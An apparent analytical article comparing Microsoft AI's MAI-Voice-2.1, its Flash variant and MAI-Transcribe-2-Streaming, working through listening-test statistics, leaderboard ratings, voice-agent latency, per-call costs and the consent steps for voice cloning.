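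Another is to refine the sound in fewer steps. Voxtral TTS runs its refining network 16 times per frame. A version trained to use two runs would cut that work by seven-eighths but might lose some fine detail. Developers can also store the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the data the chip has to read from memory. Reading that data often takes much of the time when the chip serves a single caller.

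A model can also start speaking earlier without doing less computation. It can send a shorter first piece of audio or begin after reading fewer words, which again makes the delivery harder to control.

Flash's advantage may come partly from starting earlier. If Flash needed only a twelfth of the computing, Microsoft could probably have cut the price by much more than 32%. The price is weak evidence, though, because it also depends on what customers will pay.

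Speed alone is easy to achieve. The fastest system in Artificial Analysis's comparison is Polly Standard, an older Amazon service that joins fragments of recorded speech.

### Which model for which job

MAI-Voice-2.1 is the better choice for speech prepared in advance, such as advertisements, game dialogue, audiobooks and lectures. Flash suits live agents. It also suits screen readers, because blind users often jump quickly between items and need to hear each one immediately.

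The demonstrations on Microsoft AI's product page follow this division. The standard model voices a sports commentator, a meditation guide, a pirate and a Shakespearean coffee order, while the Flash sample is for customer support. The text beside the Flash sample seems to be a leftover note to the people making the demonstration. It recommends showing a caller who talks over the agent "if supported", so it isn't evidence that Flash can handle interruptions.

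Some companies will want both models. A call centre could record its greeting and legal notices with MAI-Voice-2.1, play them back without waiting for speech to be generated, and use Flash for everything else. The Harper voice is available in both, but the company should check that callers don't hear a change when the call switches between models.

How much quality Flash loses is uncertain, because Microsoft AI has published no direct comparison of the October models and pooled their results in its test against human recordings. OpenRouter's tests of the older pair give some indication. It ran both models on the same twelve prompts and ranked the results against those of about 35 other models. The two ranked equally on seven prompts, and MAI-Voice-2-Flash ranked higher on one, an invoice line with an amount, a date and a reference number.

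MAI-Voice-2 did better on the other four. It tied for first on a sentence that switches from English to Spanish, while Flash tied for 23rd. On a sentence entirely in Spanish, it ranked 15th and Flash ranked 24th. It also tied for first on a sentence with bracketed instructions to whisper and then sound excited, while Flash tied for 18th.

In the fourth result, Flash came 35th of 36 on the sentence "Route 6 Espresso is open till nine", yet tied for first on a longer sentence that starts with the same words. A single bad take would explain this, and the other three gaps could have the same cause. Still, mixed-language speech and emotional delivery are the first things to test before choosing the new Flash over MAI-Voice-2.1.

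## What the listening tests show

Microsoft AI labels both of its listening tests of the October models "Internal" and does not say which languages, texts or voices the tests used. The table shows the results of these tests and of the two that Microsoft AI published for MAI-Voice-2 in June.

| Month | Comparison | Result | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | MAI-Voice-2 and MAI-Voice-1 | 72.1% to 27.9% | 2,500 tests |
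| June | MAI-Voice-2 and human recordings | 45.5% to 44%, with 10.5% ties | 2,222 responses |
| October | MAI-Voice-2.1 and MAI-Voice-2 | 58.9% to 41.1% | 5,032 judgments |
| October | Both 2.1 models and human recordings | 50.3% rated the synthetic voice equally or more human-like, 49.7% the human | 4,000 listeners |

### The gain over MAI-Voice-2

If the 5,032 judgments are independent of each other, the 95% margin of error on MAI-Voice-2.1's share is

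$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.589 \times 0.411}{5032}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because one listener usually judges many pairs and tends to favour the same kind of voice each time. Suppose that each person judged 20 pairs and that their answers had a correlation of 0.1. The margin would then grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 19 \times 0.1} \approx 1.7$, to 2.3 points. MAI-Voice-2.1 finished almost nine points above an even split, so chance is still a very unlikely explanation.

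Public rankings of speech models usually express such results as Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Each model has a number, and only the differences between the numbers matter. The probability that a listener prefers model A to model B is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. Equal ratings mean 50%, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Working backwards from 58.9% gives

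$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10}\frac{0.589}{0.411} \approx 62 \text{ points},$$

with a range of about 53 to 72 from the simple margin of error.

The same calculation turns June's 72.1% into 165 points, but the two tests may have differed too much to show whether Microsoft's progress slowed. MAI-Voice-1 spoke only English, so the June listeners were presumably judging English. The October test could have used any of the 15 languages shared by the two models it compared, and Microsoft may also have changed the voices, texts and listeners. The earlier model didn't speak the eight languages new to MAI-Voice-2.1, so the 58.9% doesn't cover them.

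Microsoft says the June tests were blind, meaning listeners did not know which model they were hearing. Listeners said they preferred MAI-Voice-2 for its clearer articulation, more natural pacing and higher audio fidelity. Microsoft has not published listeners' reasons for the October tests, so a buyer cannot tell whether MAI-Voice-2.1 won on emotion, pronunciation or cleaner sound.

### The comparison with human recordings

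Microsoft calls its second October test a "Turing Test". In Alan Turing's original proposal, a judge questions a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Microsoft describes ratings of how human-like the voices sounded and doesn't mention any conversation.

The 50.3% figure for the synthetic voice includes listeners who rated the two voices equally human-like, and Microsoft doesn't state how many did. If more than 0.6% of listeners did, then more listeners rated the human higher than the other way round. With June's tie rate of 10.5%, 39.8% would have rated the synthetic voice higher and 49.7% the human.

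This way of counting also raises the score that a perfect imitation would get. If nobody could hear a difference, the listeners who did choose a side should split evenly. With a share $t$ of ties, the synthetic voice would score

$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = 50\% + \frac{t}{2},$$

which is about 55% at June's tie rate. A result of 50.3% therefore suggests that some listeners could still tell the difference. It is a good result for synthetic speech all the same, but it does not show that people preferred it to a human voice.

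Microsoft pooled the two models' results, so Flash's own score is unknown. If half of the listeners heard each model, the published average of 50.3% could mean that both models scored 50.3%, or that MAI-Voice-2.1 scored 55.6% and Flash scored 45%.

The product page also invites visitors to pick the real voice from a set of clips, and says that "two in three listeners" picked a synthetic one. Microsoft does not say how many clips each listener heard. With one real voice and two synthetic ones, somebody guessing at random would be wrong two times in three, so this result is not necessarily stronger evidence than the 50.3% figure.

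In June, MAI-Voice-2 finished 1.5 points ahead of the human recordings. The margin of error on that lead is about 3.9 points, so there was no clear winner. The result is an average over 11 languages, with around 200 responses for each if Microsoft divided them evenly, so a single language's score could be off by seven points. A strong result in one language could also offset a weak one in another. The average excludes four of MAI-Voice-2's 15 languages.

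If ties count in the machine's favor, as they did in October, MAI-Voice-2 scored 56% in the June test. That is nearly six points above the October models, although listeners preferred MAI-Voice-2.1 to MAI-Voice-2 when they compared the two directly. Differences between the tests could easily explain this. The June chart shows which speech listeners preferred, while listeners in the October test chose which was more human-like, and a person can prefer a voice that sounds less human. The languages and the human recordings may also have differed, and Flash may have lowered the October average. The two percentages therefore cannot show whether Microsoft's voices came to sound more human between June and October.

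The quality of the human recordings greatly affects the results of such tests. Askable, a research company, had people rate synthetic versions of real spoken quotes and found that eight of 17 TTS models scored above the original recordings. Its raters preferred the crisp synthetic clips to real speech with background noise and hesitations. A model can therefore beat a human recording partly because its audio is cleaner. Microsoft has not described how it made its human recordings.

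Near-human scores are no longer unusual. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London found in *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* that voice clones made with leading tools sounded as realistic as recordings of people. Microsoft's result is therefore believable, but it doesn't set the company apart from its competitors. To compare them, a buyer needs a test that includes the competitors' models.

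### Outside rankings

Two companies run suitable tests. Artificial Analysis plays people two clips of the same text, hides the model names and asks them to choose one, with no ties allowed. Most of its votes come from a paid panel. It equalizes the loudness of the clips because listeners might otherwise pick the louder one. It calculates Elo ratings with the Bradley–Terry method, which finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

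Artificial Analysis keeps two rankings. In the Provider Voice Arena, each model speaks with up to eight of its own ready-made voices, divided between men and women and between American and British accents. In the Controlled Voice Arena, every model copies the same reference recordings, so that a pleasant voice can't make up for a weaker model. Unless Microsoft has added British voices since June, a MAI model would have only American voices for the first ranking. Artificial Analysis would need Microsoft's approval to copy voices before it could include a MAI model in the second.

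Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark* has a narrower test, in which listeners choose which of two clips sounds more human. It uses 500 unpublished American English texts, adapted from recorded conversations, explanations and simulated banking calls, with the hesitations and false starts of real speech left in. A native speaker also records each text, and those recordings are judged under the same rules as the models' clips. This would be a cleaner version of Microsoft's "Turing Test", because listeners have to choose and every model is compared against the same human recordings.

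Neither company appears to have published a ranking for the October voices. The "no. 1 on Artificial Analysis" in Microsoft's launch headline refers to its transcription model. Microsoft AI cites outside scores in its short descriptions of its transcription and image models, but none for MAI-Voice-2.1. The missing score is only weak evidence of a poor result, since a new model needs time to collect votes.

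In early August, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* ranked the earlier MAI-Voice-1 63rd out of 92 in the Provider Voice Arena, with 1,028 points. Azure Neural, a Microsoft system from 2018, scored 1,026. Another Microsoft model, Azure HD 2.5, scored 1,122 and costs $22 per million characters, the same as MAI-Voice-2.1. By the Elo formula, listeners would prefer Azure HD 2.5 to MAI-Voice-1 about 63% of the time. MAI-Voice-2 was not on the list.

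Adding the gains of 165 and 62 points that Microsoft measured to MAI-Voice-1's score of 1,028 would give MAI-Voice-2.1 about 1,255 points, more than any model had in August. This estimate is unreliable because Microsoft's listeners heard different texts and voices from those in the arena, but it is a specific prediction that Artificial Analysis can test.

For the second generation, OpenRouter lists ratings from Design Arena's general TTS ranking, which are 1,164 for MAI-Voice-2 and 1,120 for MAI-Voice-2-Flash. The 44-point gap means listeners would choose the standard model about 56% of the time, but it may be partly noise. According to the market-research company Sacra, Design Arena considers a rating reliable after around 200 comparisons, when its margin of error is still nearly 50 points. These ratings can't be compared with Artificial Analysis's, because each company uses its own starting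 point and tests against a different set of models.

Only 56 points separated first place from tenth on the August list, less than the gain Microsoft measured between MAI-Voice-2 and MAI-Voice-2.1. Speechify's Simba 3.2 led with 1,229 points, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus with 1,227 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS with 1,212. Price did not predict rank well. Simba 3.2 cost $10 per million characters, while ElevenLabs' Eleven v3, which came tenth, cost $100.

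The top-ranked model also changes quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked Fun-Realtime-TTS first in June, but by August that model was no longer on the list. In late September, Alibaba's newer Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS led the Controlled Voice Arena with 1,177 points, according to the news site Wallstreetcn.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, released a week before Microsoft's models, is another strong rival and supports 130 languages. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* that it came first on an audio quality benchmark from the startup Hume AI, ahead of Google's cheaper Flash-Lite version. However, Google ran the evaluation itself, and Alan Cowen, one of the two Google employees who announced the models, founded Hume AI.

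### What short clips leave out

Voters in Artificial Analysis' Speech Arena can vote after hearing only three seconds of each clip, and most of Design Arena's clips last no more than about 15 seconds. Listeners can notice a robotic tone in that time, but they can't tell whether a voice drifts over an audiobook chapter or becomes tiresome during a long call.

Rare mistakes also have little effect on a model's share of the votes. A model that garbles one sentence in a hundred loses at most one percentage point, but an agent that uses it to speak 60 sentences in a call has a 45% chance of garbling at least one. VoiceArena's *What 44,000 Human Votes Reveal About Where Text-to-Speech Models Actually Fail* (2026), which covers nine models in six languages, concludes that reliability is now a harder problem than naturalness.

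Names and numbers are a common source of such mistakes, and a wrong digit can sound natural. Design Arena avoids part of the problem by writing "four fifteen p.m." instead of "4:15 PM", so the model doesn't have to convert numerals into words. However, a language model that writes an agent's replies may well produce "4:15 PM".

Artificial Analysis tests pronunciation separately. Every model reads the same sentences, which include abbreviations, email addresses, place names and words such as "wound" that have two pronunciations. At least three people judge nearly every clip, and the score is the share of marked words and phrases that they consider natural and correct. For a bank or a pharmacy, this score may be more useful than an Elo rating, but it covers only American English.

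Telephone callers also hear the models differently from voters. Artificial Analysis recommends that voters use good headphones in a quiet room, while a traditional phone line cuts off sound above about 3,400 hertz. MAI-Voice-2's output, at 24,000 samples a second, can carry sound up to 12,000 hertz, so such a line would lose some of the "higher audio fidelity" that listeners liked in June. The votes also don't measure latency, because voters hear finished clips.

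The listening tests also have gaps in language coverage. Artificial Analysis runs its Controlled Voice Arena in ten languages, which include eight of the 23 that MAI-Voice-2.1 speaks: English, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Hindi, Chinese and Vietnamese. A good English score is only a rough guide to how well the model speaks the other 15, which include Italian, Korean and Polish.

A single vote also reflects everything a listener notices, so it can't show whether a model produced the emotion a developer requested. Design Arena leaves acted speech out of its test. Broader evaluations can measure separately the different qualities that listeners notice. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* describes one with 785,000 ratings of synthetic speech and more than 60 measures across all its tests of voice systems.

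A company can fill many of these gaps by running its own test. It could generate typical replies with both October models, including real product names and order numbers, play them over a phone line and ask native speakers which version they prefer. With 400 independent votes, the margin of error is about five points, which is small enough to detect a large loss of quality in Flash. A gap as small as 56% to 44%, which Design Arena's ratings imply for the older pair, would be only just detectable.

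## The three models as a voice agent: sequence, delay and cost

The October models can form most of a voice agent that answers phone calls. MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming turns the caller's speech into text, a language model generates the reply, and MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash speaks it. This is a three-stage pipeline, unlike a speech-to-speech model, which takes in speech and answers in speech by itself. Microsoft's release supplies the first and last stages, and the developer chooses the language model. That choice matters most to whether the agent solves the caller's problem.

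### One request from start to finish

Suppose a woman phones a delivery company and asks, "Can you bring my parcel on Friday instead of Thursday?"

The agent's program opens a connection to the transcription service when the call begins and keeps it open. With a live transcription model from OpenAI, Microsoft says, the program usually sends audio as it captures it and handles each piece of text as it comes back. The same pattern should work with Microsoft's own model. That model accepts connections in the format of OpenAI's realtime interface, according to *Microsoft AI lance MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, modèle de transcription vocale en temps réel* (2026), from the automated French news service Le Fil IA.

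The model first returns a partial transcript, the provisional text of what the caller has said so far. It may correct this as more audio arrives, so "my parcel on fry" can become "my parcel on Friday". 李 reports that the model starts producing text a little over 100 milliseconds after it receives audio. Once the wording has settled, the model issues a final transcript.

The program also needs turn detection, which means deciding when the woman has finished and the agent may answer. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed length of silence, such as half a second. A shorter wait makes the agent interrupt people who pause halfway through an order number, while a longer one delays every reply. Better methods also use what the speaker has said, since someone is unlikely to stop after "on Friday instead of". Microsoft AI doesn't mention turn detection in its specifications for the streaming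 model, so a developer should expect to add it. Azure Voice Live, one of the services that offer the model, has it built in.

Next, the language model receives the final transcript, its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools, which are functions such as "find order" or "change delivery date". The language model writes a request to use a tool, and the program runs the function and returns the result. The language model then writes the reply: "Yes, I've moved it to Friday. It should arrive before noon."

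Language models write a few words at a time, so the program can send the first sentence to Flash while the model is still writing the second. The first sentence has 29 characters and takes about two seconds to say, which is usually enough time to write and synthesize the next. Sending whole sentences gives more control over the delivery than sending smaller fragments.

### How accurate the transcript is

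The standard measure of transcription is the word error rate (WER),

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of added words and $N$ the number of words spoken. Artificial Analysis measured 2.5% for MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, the lowest of 38 streaming models and equal to one error in every 40 words.

A caller who speaks for five minutes at 150 words a minute says 750 words, so the language model would receive about 19 errors per call. Many are harmless, such as "a" for "the". If errors were spread evenly, a ten-word request would have a 22% chance of containing at least one, compared with 31% for a model with a WER of 3.6%. In practice errors cluster in difficult passages, so more requests have none.

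The table shows the October results that 李 and Le Fil IA took from Artificial Analysis, with all prices converted to dollars per hour of audio.

| Model | WER | Delay to final text | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | 2.5% | 0.13 s | $0.54 |
| xAI Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | 2.7% | 0.49 s | $0.20 |
| Meta Muse Voice Transcribe | 3.1% | 0.16 s | $0.18 |
| Cartesia Ink Preview | 3.1% | 0.11 s | not given |
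| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.6% | 0.14 s | $0.39 |
| Cartesia Ink-2 | 4.0% | 0.07 s | $0.24 |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live | 4.0% | not given | $0.54 |

Microsoft's lead over xAI in accuracy is only two words in a thousand. Scores can change by more than that between tests. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-WER Streaming* (2026) gave Cartesia's Ink-2 a WER of 3.6% or 3.7%, depending on the setup, and by October its score was 4.0%. Microsoft's combination of accuracy and speed is more impressive, because xAI's model takes almost four times as long and the faster Cartesia models make at least a quarter more errors. Other fast models can be far less accurate than Cartesia's. In June, Deepgram's Flux returned its text in 0.02 seconds but made about one error in every 14 words.

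The test is only a rough guide to real calls. Half of the score comes from AgentTalk, a private set of 469 clips with about 250 minutes of speech to voice agents. Keeping the clips private stops developers from training on them, but the participants read scripted prompts aloud (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and people reading a script hesitate and correct themselves less than real callers do. The other half comes from European Parliament speeches and company earnings calls. The earnings calls are much harder to transcribe. In June, the best streaming model had a WER of 5.3% on them and 2.8% on AgentTalk.

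The benchmark also covers only English, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026), while the streaming model supports 60 languages. MAI-Transcribe-2, a related batch model, which transcribes complete recordings, has an average WER of 5.2% across the 60 languages on FLEURS, a public test, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026). Microsoft AI's product page leaves the streaming model's FLEURS entry blank. The streaming model probably does somewhat worse, since it has to commit to words with less context. In English, it scores 2.5%, against 2% for the batch model.

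### Names, product terms and missing languages

MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming lacks three features of the batch model: keyword hints, speaker labels and word timestamps.

Keyword hints matter most to an agent because one wrong name can send it to the wrong account. A developer gives the model a list of terms, such as customers' names or medicines, and the model favours those terms when the sound is ambiguous, as Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5* explains for an earlier model. Without a list, a pharmacy's agent might receive "selects a" when a caller asks for Celexa, an antidepressant. Such mistakes barely affect WER, because names make up a small share of all words.

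The language model can correct some of these errors. If the program gives it the caller's prescriptions, it can work out that "selects a" probably means Celexa. However, it receives only the text and cannot check the audio. Where a mistake would be serious, the agent should read the name back, ask the caller to spell it, or have the caller type a number on the keypad.

A developer could also use the batch model in the first stage. The program would wait until turn detection marks the end of a request, then send it as a short clip with a list of keywords. Microsoft already promotes a newer batch model as the "listening layer" of a voice agent, at $0.10 an hour (*MAI-Transcribe-2.5*, 2026). The agent would transcribe names more accurately at a lower price, but would have no partial transcripts to work from while the caller talks.

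The missing speaker labels are less of a problem on an ordinary phone call, because the agent's program already keeps the agent's speech separate from the caller's. They matter when two people share a phone or a television is on in the background, since the transcript mixes everyone's words together. Missing timestamps make it harder to find a spoken card number in the recording and delete it. A company can get both speaker labels and timestamps by running MAI-Transcribe-2 on the recording afterwards, which costs 1.7 cents for a ten-minute call.

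The transcription model detects the language continuously, so a caller can switch from English to Japanese mid-call. Japanese is one of at least 37 languages that the transcription model supports but the voice models don't, so the developer has to either use another TTS model, which changes the voice, or transfer the caller to a person.

### Starting work before the caller finishes

Partial transcripts let an agent start working while the caller is still speaking. After she says "Can you bring my parcel", the program can look up her open orders by her phone number. If the lookup takes 0.8 seconds and she talks for two more seconds, the result is ready before she stops.

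In general, an early start that turns out to be useful saves the shorter of two times: how long the task takes, $T$, and how long the caller goes on talking, $a$. If a share $p$ of early starts are useful, the average saving is

$$p \times \min(T, a).$$

With $p = 0.9$ in this example, that is 0.72 seconds, more than twice the combined delay of the two Microsoft models. Good use of partial transcripts could therefore matter more than a slightly faster voice.

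Partial transcripts can also be wrong or incomplete. The model may correct a word, changing "fifteen" to "fifty" once the rest of the word arrives. At other times every word is right but the caller hasn't finished, as when "Cancel my order" becomes "Cancel my order if it hasn't shipped yet." A more accurate transcription model would not prevent the second problem, because the caller had not yet said the condition when the agent started work.

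The program therefore has to compare each new version of the text with the one it used for its early work. If the woman changes Friday to Saturday, the program can keep her order details but must discard the Friday delivery slots and look up Saturday's. She waits about as long as she would have without the early start, and the company pays for a wasted lookup. An agent can also prepare spoken replies in advance and discard them if the request changes. A discarded reply of 150 characters costs about 0.2 cents with Flash, plus the language model's charge.

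This is safe as long as the early work only involves reading information or drafting a reply. Moving a delivery or taking a payment should wait for the final transcript, and usually for the caller's confirmation.

The accuracy of the partial transcripts in the middle of a sentence is unknown. Artificial Analysis reports a "first partial" score, but takes it from the first text to arrive after speech has ended, when the model has already received the whole request. The score therefore doesn't support Le Fil IA's conclusion that an agent can reason and call tools before the user has finished. It is useful for answering a quick "yes" or "no", but it doesn't measure how often the text changes while somebody is talking.

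Reports of the score also differ slightly. 李 and Le Fil IA give 2.5% after 0.12 seconds, while 环球网's *微软推出流式转录模型 MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Microsoft's announcement, gives 2.8%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026) reproduces Artificial Analysis' own post, which ranks the model first for both partial and final text but gives only one figure, 2.5%.

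Microsoft also claims that in its internal tests of dictation and captions, live text appeared about twice as fast as with the closest competitor. That suggests an agent could start work sooner, if the text is stable enough to act on.

### Adding up the delay

With published figures for the first and last stages, the caller's wait comes to

$$0.13 + L + 0.15 = 0.28 + L \text{ seconds},$$

where $L$ is the time the language model and its tools need to produce a first sentence. The 0.13 seconds is Artificial Analysis' measurement of the time to the final transcript. The 0.15 is the end-to-end latency that press accounts give for Flash, on the assumption that it measures the time to the first sound.

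Microsoft has not published an end-to-end latency for MAI-Voice-2.1. If network and serving time add about 0.1 seconds, as they do for Flash, its model latency of 0.55 seconds would become about 0.66 seconds end to end, and the caller's wait would be $0.79 + L$ seconds. The table shows this wait for three assumed values of $L$.

| Language model and tools | Wait with Flash | Wait with MAI-Voice-2.1 |
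|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s (short answer) | 0.58 s | 1.09 s |
| 0.5 s (longer instructions) | 0.78 s | 1.29 s |
| 1.5 s (answer needs a tool) | 1.78 s | 2.29 s |

The choice of voice model matters most for short answers, where the wait is nearly twice as long with MAI-Voice-2.1 as with MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash. When the agent has to query a slow database, the wait is long with either model, and having the agent say "Let me check that for you" while the query runs helps more than switching models.

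People in conversation leave about 0.2 seconds between one speaker and the next. The pipeline can't match that even with an instant language model, because the other two stages take 0.28 seconds. People need roughly 0.6 seconds to prepare even one word, so they start planning their reply before the other person has finished. An agent that works from partial transcripts can likewise start preparing its reply before the speaker finishes.

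The comparison also flatters the agent, because the human gap is the whole silence and the sum of 0.28 seconds leaves several things out.

Turn detection is probably the largest of these delays. Artificial Analysis starts timing when Silero VAD, a program that detects speech in audio, registers the end of speech. An agent that waits for half a second of silence adds most of that half-second before it answers. Published delays can also depend heavily on the setup. In June, Cartesia's Ink-2 took 0.21 seconds to return final text with its own turn detection and 0.09 seconds when it received the end-of-turn signal from outside. In a real call, another component has to produce that signal, and the caller waits for it too.

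The sum already includes some network time. Artificial Analysis measures until the text arrives, so its 0.13 seconds includes a trip from Microsoft's service to the tester. Microsoft AI lists about 128 milliseconds for the same model and labels it model inference. The figures are so close that they may be the same measurement, in which case Microsoft's label is wrong. A developer whose program or language model runs in another region has to add time for the extra trips. Phone calls add more delay, because the phone network takes time to carry the caller's voice to the agent and the reply back.

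With half a second each for turn detection and the language model, and 0.2 seconds for telephony, the wait with Flash is

$$0.13 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.48 \text{ seconds},$$

or about seven times the human gap. According to 李, Microsoft says that its two fast models leave agents more time to reason, use tools and check answers while keeping close to the pace of human conversation. The first half of that is right: compared with a pipeline using Grok for transcription and MAI-Voice-2.1 for speech, Microsoft's fast pair saves about 0.87 seconds. The second half depends on parts that Microsoft's figures don't cover.

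Flash may also take longer than 0.15 seconds in practice. OpenRouter's delays for the previous voice models imply about 0.7 seconds of network and serving time there. If the new Flash had the same overhead, the total delay would be $0.88 + L$ seconds, not counting any turn detection.

Averages also hide occasional slow replies. If each of the three stages is independently slow 5% of the time, then 14% of replies have at least one slow stage. In a call with 30 replies, that is about four slow replies. Developers can find the cause by recording how long each stage takes. Microsoft (2026) made its own service for building voice agents generally available in November and included a record of each turn that shows whether speech recognition, the language model, a tool or speech synthesis delayed the reply. The service connects to existing phone systems such as Teams Phone, Twilio and Genesys, so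 a company can measure these delays on its own calls.

### When the caller interrupts

Callers often talk over an agent, especially when it has misunderstood them. The program around the three models has to handle these interruptions, which involves more than stopping the sound.

The program has to keep transcribing while the agent speaks. It must also remove any echo of the agent's voice from the incoming audio. Otherwise the agent's words will be transcribed as if the caller had spoken them, because the streaming model doesn't label speakers.

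The program then has to decide whether a sound is an interruption. Stopping at the first noise is fastest, but a cough or an "mm-hm" would also silence the agent. Waiting for a partial transcript lets the program distinguish "mm-hm" from "no, stop", but adds a little more than a tenth of a second plus network time.

When the caller really has interrupted, the program stops playback and discards the audio the caller has not heard. It should also cut the agent's last reply in the conversation history to the part the caller heard. Suppose the agent was reading out a refund policy and the caller cut in after four seconds. At 15 characters a second, the caller heard about 60 characters. If the history contains the whole policy, the language model may later respond as if the caller knows about a fee the agent never mentioned.

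Tools must be handled separately, because stopping the voice does not stop a change they have already started. If the woman says "no, wait" just after the program has moved her delivery, the agent has to move it back.

Interruptions also waste a little money, because generated speech is charged for even if the caller never hears it. Forty-five seconds of Flash speech costs one cent. Generating one sentence at a time limits the waste and makes it easier to record what the caller heard.

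A false alarm in turn detection causes much the same trouble. If the woman pauses after "Can you bring my parcel on Friday" and the agent starts answering, her next words, "instead of Thursday", look like an interruption. The program should then join the two pieces into one request rather than treat the second as a new one.

### What a ten-minute call costs

Suppose a call lasts ten minutes and the agent speaks for half of it, at 900 characters a minute. Transcription at $0.54 an hour costs

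$$\frac{10}{60} \times \$0.54 = \$0.09.$$

The agent speaks $5 \times 900 = 4{,}500$ characters, which cost

$$4{,}500 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.068$$

with Flash, or $0.099 with MAI-Voice-2.1. The two Microsoft stages therefore cost about 16 cents with Flash and 19 cents with MAI-Voice-2.1.

Transcription accounts for more than half of the 16 cents. The calculation assumes that the program sends audio for the whole ten minutes, including the five in which the agent is speaking. Sending only the caller's turns would halve the transcription cost to 4.5 cents, but the agent would need another way to detect interruptions.

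The largest omission is the language model. Its cost grows faster than the length of the call, because the program normally sends the whole conversation again with each request. Suppose that the agent replies 30 times, its instructions and tool descriptions take up 2,000 tokens, and each exchange adds 150 more. The language model then reads

$$30 \times 2{,}000 + 150 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 30) \approx 130{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

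At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, that costs 13 cents, nearly as much as the two speech stages together. Many providers charge less for text they have already processed, which would reduce this figure. A stronger language model, extra requests for tools, or replies drafted from partial transcripts would increase it.

The 16 cents also doesn't cover the phone line, hosting for the program, any fee for a service that connects the stages, or the staff who take over calls the agent can't handle.

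The $0.54 transcription price is also temporary. Microsoft AI describes it as a limited-time price, and both 李 and Le Fil IA report that it ends at the close of 2026. Microsoft's page gives no price for 2027, so a company planning a service for that year can't count on the current figure. If the transcription price doubled, the two speech stages would cost about 25 cents a call with Flash.

### Whether the agent is low-cost

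Microsoft's transcription is among the most expensive in the October comparison. It costs the same as Google's, about 2.7 times as much as xAI's and three times as much as Meta's. Flash, by contrast, is near the cheap end of the voice models that Syftly listed in June.

The table combines these prices for the same ten-minute call, with one company supplying both stages. The speech prices of Microsoft's competitors are from June and may have changed.

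| Company and models | Transcription | Speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | $0.090 | $0.054* | $0.144* |
| Microsoft: MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash | $0.090 | $0.068 | $0.158 |
| Microsoft: MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, MAI-Voice-2.1 | $0.090 | $0.099 | $0.189 |
| Deepgram: Flux, Aura-2 | $0.065 | $0.135 | $0.200 |
| Cartesia: Ink-2, Sonic 3.5 | $0.040 | $0.176* | $0.216* |
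| ElevenLabs: Scribe v2 Realtime, Eleven v3 | $0.065 | $0.450 | $0.515 |

The asterisks mark listed prices that probably understate the real cost. Google's 1.4-cent advantage would disappear if its speech cost 25% more than the listed price. The ElevenLabs total is high partly because Eleven v3 is not the company's fastest or cheapest model, and a developer would probably choose a different one for phone calls.

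Microsoft's pair is cheaper than most of these combinations, but developers can also buy the two stages from different companies. Meta's transcription with Microsoft's Flash would cost $0.098 a call, 38% less than the all-Microsoft pair. Replacing Flash in that combination with Speechify's Simba 3.2, which led Artificial Analysis' August voice ranking and costs $10 per million characters, would lower the total to $0.075. "Low-cost" fairly describes Flash, but not the transcription model or the two together.

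In the ten-minute call, Microsoft's model would make about 19 transcription errors and Meta's about 23. Microsoft's model costs the company six cents more and avoids four or five errors, which is a little over one cent per error. That is worth the money if one of those errors would have sent a parcel to the wrong address, but it is poor value if the agent only gives out opening hours.

Microsoft's model makes only one or two fewer errors than xAI's for nearly the same extra money, but it returns the final text 0.36 seconds sooner. Over 30 replies, the caller hears about 11 seconds less silence.

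For a call centre that handles 120,000 such calls a month, Microsoft's transcription costs $7,200 more than Meta's, nearly twice what the centre saves by choosing Flash over MAI-Voice-2.1. The centre could run both transcription models on a few hundred of its own recorded calls and count the mistakes in names, addresses and order numbers, which the published error rates do not show separately.

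## Voice cloning, consent and disclosure

Both October models can copy a real person's voice from about five seconds of recorded speech, a feature called voice prompting. Microsoft also sells an older kind of custom voice, which requires 30 minutes to three hours of speech and 20 to 40 hours of computing because the company trains a model for each speaker. Voice prompting skips that training, so a fraudster could copy a voice from a voicemail greeting almost immediately. Microsoft therefore restricts the feature to approved customers.

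### How a company gets a cloned voice

Microsoft documented the procedure for MAI-Voice-2 in June, and it probably still applies. 李 reports that both October models include consent measures, and Microsoft's *Turn enterprise knowledge into a personalized voice and avatar agent in minutes*, from 30 October, still asks for a short sample and a recorded consent statement. The steps are:

1. The company applies for access and describes its intended use. In a support thread begun by Amrutha M (2026), *Custom Avatar*, moderators said that approval typically takes one to two weeks and that only customers who work directly with a Microsoft account team are eligible. The thread concerns video avatars, which share an application form with cloned voices.
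2. The speaker records a consent statement. In the wording that Microsoft prescribes, speakers give their own name, name the company and acknowledge that it will create and use a synthetic version of their voice. The company enters both names, which must match the recording.
3. The company uploads the statement and a voice sample. The service turns them into a speaker profile, a stored description of the voice with its own ID.
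4. The developer sends text to the speech service with that ID in place of the name of a ready-made voice such as Harper.

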